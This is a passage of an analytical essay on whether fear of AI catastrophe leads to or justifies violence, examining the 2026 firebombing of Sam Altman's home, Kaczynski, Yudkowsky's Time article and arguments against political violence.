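People can also hold both views, or move from one to the other. Someone who fears superintelligence may conclude that no government will ever restrain the companies, then that the whole economic system is to blame, and end up close to Kaczynski's position. Someone who already hates industrial society may adopt the extinction argument because it sounds more urgent than a complaint about dignity. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), which Abrams published with GNET in November, describes a sliding scale from anarcho-primitivists who want to destroy the industrial system to attackers whose concern is AI. She adds that hostility to technology also runs through movements with other aims, such as eco-fascism. A scale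 is a reasonable way to describe this range of beliefs, but it does not imply that everyone at the AI end is moving toward the other.

A credible pause in AI development might calm someone who fears extinction, but it would do almost nothing for someone who wants the electricity grid destroyed. Former allies may also have more influence over an attacker who fears extinction. A campaigner who believes in the danger can tell a frightened newcomer that an attack would discredit the cause, and the newcomer may listen. Kaczynski's admirers are less likely to listen to anyone who wants to keep modern technology.

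### Whether rhetoric causes attacks

In a blog post after the attack, Altman at first blamed words. He mentioned an "incendiary article" about him, apparently a profile in The New Yorker, and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He also said that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. But the profile appeared in the week of the attack, and by January Moreno-Gama had already talked about killing technology executives. The profile may have influenced the timing, but it came too late to have given him the idea.

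Abrams argues more broadly in her July article that apocalyptic talk about AI may be making political violence worse. She cites Moreno-Gama's prediction, in the podcast interview, that AI would probably wipe out humanity, and writes that this way of thinking "later led him to attack" Altman, stating as fact both that he did it and why. She also draws analogies to the Islamic State, which used a vision of the end of days to justify its brutality, and to white supremacists who have attacked infrastructure to hasten the collapse of the present order.

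These analogies show that apocalyptic belief and violence can go together, but not how often the belief leads to violence, or whether violent groups adopt apocalyptic beliefs to excuse violence they already want to commit. The Islamic State also had territory, money and an army, so its violence had many other causes.

Abrams's other recent case is the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader had come to see AI as a threat and to accept violence as a way to stop it. She notes that the leader did not represent the wider community that discusses such ideas. The case is also weaker than it sounds, because the dead include a landlord, a border patrol agent and one member's parents, and it is hard to see how killing any of them would have stopped AI.

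The researchers Combs interviewed instead blame the claim that disruptive AI is inevitable. Their explanation is plausible, since people who think nobody will listen may see violence as their only choice. But it rests on expert judgement, not on a measurement of how many people become violent after hearing that AI is inevitable. The text Villalobos quotes from the document also does not fit this explanation well, because somebody who issues a last warning and tells Altman to redeem himself seems to think that the people in charge could still change course.

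Abrams's November article for GNET comes closest to providing data. She quotes a study that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. The study is better evidence than an analogy because it compares people who fear technology with others, instead of looking only at attackers. Showing that rhetoric causes attacks would also require evidence that rhetoric causes the fear and that support for violence leads to attacks.

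The association could have another cause. People who have lost a job, for example, may become both more afraid of technology and more willing to approve of violence, even if they have never heard anyone predict extinction. Approving of violence in a survey is also very different from committing it. If one person in ten approves and one in a million acts, the reasons people approve may do little to explain why that one person acts.

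The attack on Altman's home tells us even less on its own. If such attacks are independent of one another, one attack in a year is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with an underlying rate anywhere from about one in forty years to more than five a year. So one attack can't show that the danger is small or that it is growing, let alone that a particular style of writing made it grow.

A few cases also can't show what the attackers would have done if they had believed something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 million American adults fear extinction from AI and that one adult in 10 million attacks a public figure each year regardless of belief. Three people who fear extinction will then carry out attacks each year, even if their fear has made nobody more violent. Some of them will probably choose targets in the AI industry and leave behind writings about extinction, and their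 attacks would look the same as violence caused by doomerism.

In that example the belief still matters, because it affects whom the attackers choose. If Ward is right that her client was psychotic, his fear of AI might likewise have affected his choice of target without causing his illness. Calmer rhetoric might then protect Altman without reducing total violence. If the belief itself makes people violent, calmer rhetoric would also reduce total violence. Nothing yet published about Moreno-Gama shows which possibility is correct, and whether such a belief could ever justify an attack is a separate question.

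Researchers could get better evidence by randomly assigning people to read an alarming account of AI risk, a calm account of the same risk, or something unrelated, and then asking about their support for violence. This would separate the effect of tone from that of the claim, which matters because Abrams wants AI leaders to stay open about risks and change only how they talk about them. Because the experiment would measure only attitudes, studying attacks would require recording threats and plots against AI companies over many years, including those by people with ordinary grievances such as a lost job, and checking whether they rise after alarming statements or after layoffs.

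## Whether belief in an AI catastrophe justifies violence

AI safety groups quickly condemned the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported condemnations from both PauseAI and Stop AI, and Anthony Aguirre called the attack "utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). The Dossier accepted that such condemnations seemed sincere but argued that they contradicted the groups' beliefs. It asked what moral framework allows people to stop at articles and speeches if AI companies may be about to kill everyone.

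### The charge and its missing premise

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows.

1. There is a substantial chance that advanced AI will kill everyone.
2. The greater a harm is, the more extreme the action that people may take to prevent it.
3. Lawful means, such as petitions, legislation and treaties, have failed or will fail.
4. Violence against the people and companies building AI would make the catastrophe less likely.
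5. So anyone who believes in the danger must approve of such violence, and anyone who condemns it is inconsistent or insincere.

The Dossier never states the fourth premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The Dossier blames the second premise on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever has the best consequences, and says that most AI safety advocates openly embrace this view. But many people who fear extinction are not utilitarians, and even a utilitarian would reject an attack that made extinction more likely, whatever the attacker hoped for.

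Ordinary morality does not support the second premise either. Most people and most legal systems accept killing in defence of others only if the threat is imminent, nothing milder would stop it, and the force is proportionate to the harm. The size of the harm affects only the last condition. So someone can believe that AI may well kill everyone within ten years and consistently deny that killing an executive today meets the first two.

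Many people have made the charge on social media, often as a taunt. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples, including a demand that people who fear extinction "have the courage of your convictions". He describes the charge as a trap, because advocates who supported violence would be dangerous and have to be stopped, while those who condemn it supposedly don't mean what they say and can be ignored.

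Willingness to attack people is a poor test of sincerity. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published three days after the attack, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that people who feared nuclear war after 1945 spent years building an international system to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because they thought that might work. They did not assault the owners of uranium mines to prove that their fear was sincere.

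However, the reasoning in the charge does occur to some people who fear AI. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* reports that Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is accused of the attack, had told an interviewer that people should try every peaceful method before considering violence, which comes close to the third premise. The same article reports that a co-founder of Stop AI allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders in 2025 after saying that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Advocates therefore have a practical reason to answer the argument, even when the person making it is only trying to embarrass them.

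### Kaczynski's justification of killing

Kaczynski wrote in the manifesto that he killed people because nobody would otherwise have noticed it (96). He separately justified the far larger number of deaths that the end of industrial society would cause by weighing them against the loss of freedom and dignity (167–169).

Anyone with an unpopular essay could use the justification in paragraph 96 equally well. To make the case for his own essay in particular, Kaczynski needed to show that its message was worth the lives of strangers and that gaining readers through murder would help his cause. The murders did bring him readers, but most of them first knew him as a murderer, which is why opponents of AI safety now find his name useful.

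AI safety advocates reject most of the premises of Kaczynski's larger justification. They do not think that freedom from large organisations is worth billions of lives, or that people must give up all modern technology to get rid of one dangerous part. They also think laws and treaties might work.

The difference in values does not by itself answer the charge, though, and in one way makes it harder to answer. Kaczynski had to persuade people that dignity matters more than survival, and Moen objects that he never defended the unusual values this requires. Someone with ordinary values who fears extinction might still wonder whether killing one person could be justified if it saved eight billion.

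A more important difference is that Kaczynski wanted the technological system to break down, so disorder served his goal, and a frightened public or a paralysed government might have helped him. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, requires legislatures to pass it, rival governments to trust each other enough to sign it, inspectors to enforce it, and the public to support it for years. An attack that makes any of these less likely works against the ban, even if it kills its target.

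### The article in Time

Critics who say that AI safety advocates already endorse violence usually cite Yudkowsky's March 2023 article for Time, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. He was responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause, which he thought was far too little. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of chips used to train AI and to limit the computing power anyone could use for training, with no exception for militaries. International agreements would keep the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and nuclear-armed members should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange". Will Henshall of Time reports that the article came up at a White House press briefing.

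Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* took this to mean that the world should threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries that continued the research. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, called the proposal "kind of batshit crazy" because it would risk actually dooming humanity in order to prevent a theoretical doom. Others have shortened it to a call for bombing data centres, which makes it sound like something an individual could do.

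Yudkowsky replied in 2026 that opponents had invented quotations, that he had never used the phrase "bombing datacenters", and that he had proposed conventional air strikes, not nuclear ones. He said the risk of nuclear exchange he had mentioned was that the targeted country might respond with nuclear weapons. He had in mind governments enforcing an existing ban, and "absolutely not some guy with a truck bomb" who attacked one data centre while all the others kept running.

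The article supports him on both points, since it addresses governments throughout and mentions no nuclear attack by the coalition. But Vice was right that he would accept a risk of enormous loss of life, as he wrote that diplomats should prioritize preventing extinction from AI over preventing a full nuclear exchange. A reader can consider that position reckless without believing that it encourages anyone to throw a firebomb.

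### Whether a strike would start a war

Vice's main objection was that an air strike by either the United States or China on a data centre in the other country "would start a war, full stop", which is probably true. But in the arrangement Yudkowsky now describes, those two countries would be partners in the ban, and the target would be a country that defied both. His example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. The allies would sincerely warn North Korea that they were terrified and would destroy the data centre if it wasn't closed. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for it.

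This is only a judgement about how a secretive government would behave. India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases in May 2025 and neither used a nuclear weapon, which is some evidence that nuclear powers can suffer a conventional attack without a nuclear response. But they stopped fighting within days, and a government that had staked its future on an AI project might be more desperate.

How much this risk matters depends mostly on how likely extinction is. If a strike had a 5% chance of causing a nuclear war that killed a billion people (both numbers are invented), it would cause 50 million deaths on average. With about eight billion people alive, the strike would save lives on average only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Yudkowsky, who according to Henshall put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 99%, would consider that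 threshold very low. Someone who puts that chance at 0.1% would conclude that no strike could meet it. The two disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they may still agree about when states may use force.

Threats might also fail because the country thinks the allies are bluffing, or because it hides its data centres and works faster. A coalition that included the United States and China could also enforce a ban by milder means, such as sanctions and cutting off the supply of advanced chips. These would probably stop most countries long before anyone considered an air strike.

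### Force by states and force by individuals

Yudkowsky begins *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* with P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all taxation ultimately rests on a gun, and admits that a bullet makes the same hole whoever fires it. He argues that lawful force differs because, when it works well, it is predictable and avoidable. It comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn, so a person who pays her taxes knows that nobody will shoot her for not paying them. People can't protect themselves this way from strangers who have each decided privately who deserves to die.

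The head of an AI company could avoid force under a ban by obeying it, whereas Altman could not have avoided a firebomb by obeying any rule. Nearly everybody accepts this distinction, since people who want the police to arrest burglars do not thereby approve of someone going to a suspected burglar's home and shooting him. If proposing a law counted as a call for violence, almost every political proposal would count as one too.

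The strikes described in the Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* would be less clearly lawful. One commenter in an online discussion of the article objected that attacking a country that never signed a treaty is not treaty enforcement. Another replied that a country that openly flouted the Biological Weapons Convention might also face military action, even if it had not signed. The podcaster Liron Shapira, who debated the article with John Alioto in 2026, thinks the article has the same structure as any proposal for international law.

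The objection is a good one, because treaties generally bind only the countries that join them, and the United Nations Charter forbids attacks on other states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Yudkowsky conceded on Twitter in 2023 that threatening countries outside the agreement would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 air strike on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent. But the Security Council unanimously condemned that strike, and some historians think it pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme. The Council's approval would largely remove the legal problem with strikes on illegal data centres, but Russia, as a permanent member, could veto it.

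A government strike on a data centre could be illegal and still differ from a private killing. Governments would have to give public warnings, persuade allies and answer for the result, and the target country could prevent the strike by closing the data centre.

Another reader thought that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on the state. This reader argued that the English Parliament's war against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament kept to rules that the king was breaking, and that states can be as capricious as criminals. Some states are, and that might justify resisting a tyrant, but it does much less to justify attacking the head of a company in a country where people can still vote, sue, protest and publish.

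Haldar worries that even lawful enforcement would require a police state, with inspectors in every chip factory and no private computing. Yudkowsky replies that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world tyranny, and that few people would want to spend billions of dollars on an illegal data centre. This reply is persuasive as long as dangerous AI requires large data centres, but much less so if home computers eventually become powerful enough.

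### Whether attacks would reduce the danger

Yudkowsky replies to the charge by disputing the fourth premise, that violence would make the catastrophe less likely. He argues that no single person or company is necessary to the development of AI. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he runs, Google would fire and replace him. If one company were ruined, others would buy the chips it would have used. Superintelligence can also kill people on the other side of the world from its data centre, so a ban has to work everywhere.

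He contrasts this with campaigns in which partial success helps. Stopping one coal-fired power plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. But stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because in his view everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compares the believer to a parent whose child has terminal cancer. Killing puppies will not cure the child, whether the parent is 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis.

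This also answers The Dossier's closing question of what believers will do if coalitions fail and democracy is too slow. On Yudkowsky's view, everybody would probably die if lawful means failed, but unlawful means still would not work.

One reader thought the comparison with puppies would not persuade anyone tempted by violence, since Altman, unlike a puppy, has something to do with the problem. Such a person might hope to gain time or to frighten other executives into slowing down. Even on Yudkowsky's assumptions, gaining time might be worth something, because a treaty could be agreed in the meantime. His argument against violence therefore needs the claim that attacks make a treaty less likely, as well as the claim that executives are replaceable.

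There are several reasons to think that attacks hurt the cause of AI safety. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by an AI safety advocate, argues that they would help critics discredit the movement. Critics had begun using the firebombing this way within days. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that violence would move the contest from ideas, where advocates can compete, to physical force, where companies and states would quickly defeat them. Yudkowsky thinks that some people who want faster AI development taunt his side because they expect violence to help their own side politically. If they thought violence would work, he says, they would be afraid of provoking it.

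He also cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often. In the best-known study, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. But these campaigns sought to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or win independence, which differs greatly from trying to regulate an industry. Groups may also turn to violence when their position is already hopeless, which would make violence look less effective than it is.

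Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised further doubts. The American revolutionaries won by force, and one reader suspected that successful violent movements later hide or excuse their violence. Another had reviewed the research on protests and was 80% confident that violent protests do not work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. The evidence is therefore somewhat stronger for the claim that attacks would not help than for the claim that they would do harm.

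There are signs that lawful means can achieve something. Yudkowsky recounts telling people who had proposed a national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence abroad could kill Americans just as easily. They later added a restriction on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. The change was small and the proposal has not become law, but an advocate who can influence legislation by talking has little reason to accept the third premise.

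PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) makes another practical argument, that peaceful movements give frightened people something constructive to do. Without such movements, it says, these people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. This is plausible but hard to test. PauseAI's moderators had warned Moreno-Gama about one ambiguous message, but if he is guilty, the warning evidently did not change his mind.

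### An illustration with expected deaths

A calculation with invented numbers shows why high stakes do not automatically favour violence. Suppose that an attack on an AI company has a 1% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, perhaps because it causes a useful delay. It also has a 5% chance of raising the risk by the same amount, perhaps because governments stop listening to people who want a ban. The average change in the risk is

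(5% × 0.1) − (1% × 0.1) = 0.004 percentage points

With eight billion people alive, the chance of a useful delay prevents 80,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a backlash adds 400,000. The attack therefore causes a net 320,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone it kills directly.

Higher stakes do not strengthen the case for an attack. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, made this point in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Haldar criticizes longtermists, who give great moral weight to people in the distant future, for citing an estimate that 10⁵⁸ minds might one day exist. If the calculation includes all of them, the expected loss from the attack is 4 × 10⁵³ lives. Raising the number of lives at stake multiplies the harm as much as the benefit, so it cannot make a harmful attack beneficial.

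But somebody else could choose different numbers. If the chance of a useful delay were 5% and the chance of a backlash 1%, the same attack would save 320,000 lives on average. Nobody has measured either chance, and a desperate person may easily persuade himself that his attack will be the one that works. If the calculation includes 10⁵⁸ lives, it would justify killing a billion people to raise humanity's chance of survival by anything more than one part in 10⁴⁹. No one could estimate a probability that precisely. Haldar is right that a person who lets such sums decide everything has no limit on what he might do.

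Errors are also more dangerous when anyone can act alone. Suppose attacks do more harm than good, and 10,000 frightened people each try to work out whether an attack is justified. If only one in a thousand gets it wrong, ten people will conclude that they ought to attack someone, and the correct reasoning of the other 9,990 won't stop them.

### Firm moral limits

For these reasons, many AI safety advocates oppose violence on moral grounds as well as for its consequences. Mowshowitz writes that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says that attacks like the one on Altman's home work against the group's objectives, "but more to the point, they are morally wrong".

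Yudkowsky's essay mostly argues that violence would fail, because he thinks this will also convince readers whom a moral argument would not. One critic replied on Twitter that Yudkowsky's only logical reason for rejecting smaller acts of violence was that they are less effective than larger ones. Mowshowitz answers that people stress the practical point because it is less obvious, while nearly everyone already agrees that such violence is immoral. That is a fair defence of Yudkowsky's motives, but a condemnation that rests only on a forecast of failure is weaker than one that also rests on morality, because someone who expects violence to work would have no reason to hold back.

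nablatheta, in *Terrorism is bad actually*, gives a reason for a firm limit that does not depend on any forecast about AI. Everyone thinks that their own cause is the most important. If all of them resorted to violence and society failed to restrain them, the agreement that lets people settle disputes peacefully would collapse, and everybody would be worse off, including those who had been right.

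Mowshowitz reports that some people who want faster AI development have threatened its opponents, reasoning that AI will cure diseases and so anyone who delays it is a murderer. This has the same form as the reasoning that AI safety advocates are accused of. Anyone who accepts that enormous stakes justify violence has to accept it for both sides, and each side's fear of the other then becomes a further reason to attack first.

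An absolute rule against political violence is still hard to defend. Most people admire the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944. But Hitler was already having millions of people murdered, he had abolished every lawful means of removing him, and his death might well have ended the war sooner. The danger from superintelligence is a forecast that informed people dispute, lawful means of preventing it remain, and AI companies would go on without any particular executive. A person who allows exceptions in extreme cases would need strong evidence that an attack would prevent extinction and that nothing else could, and nobody has produced such evidence.
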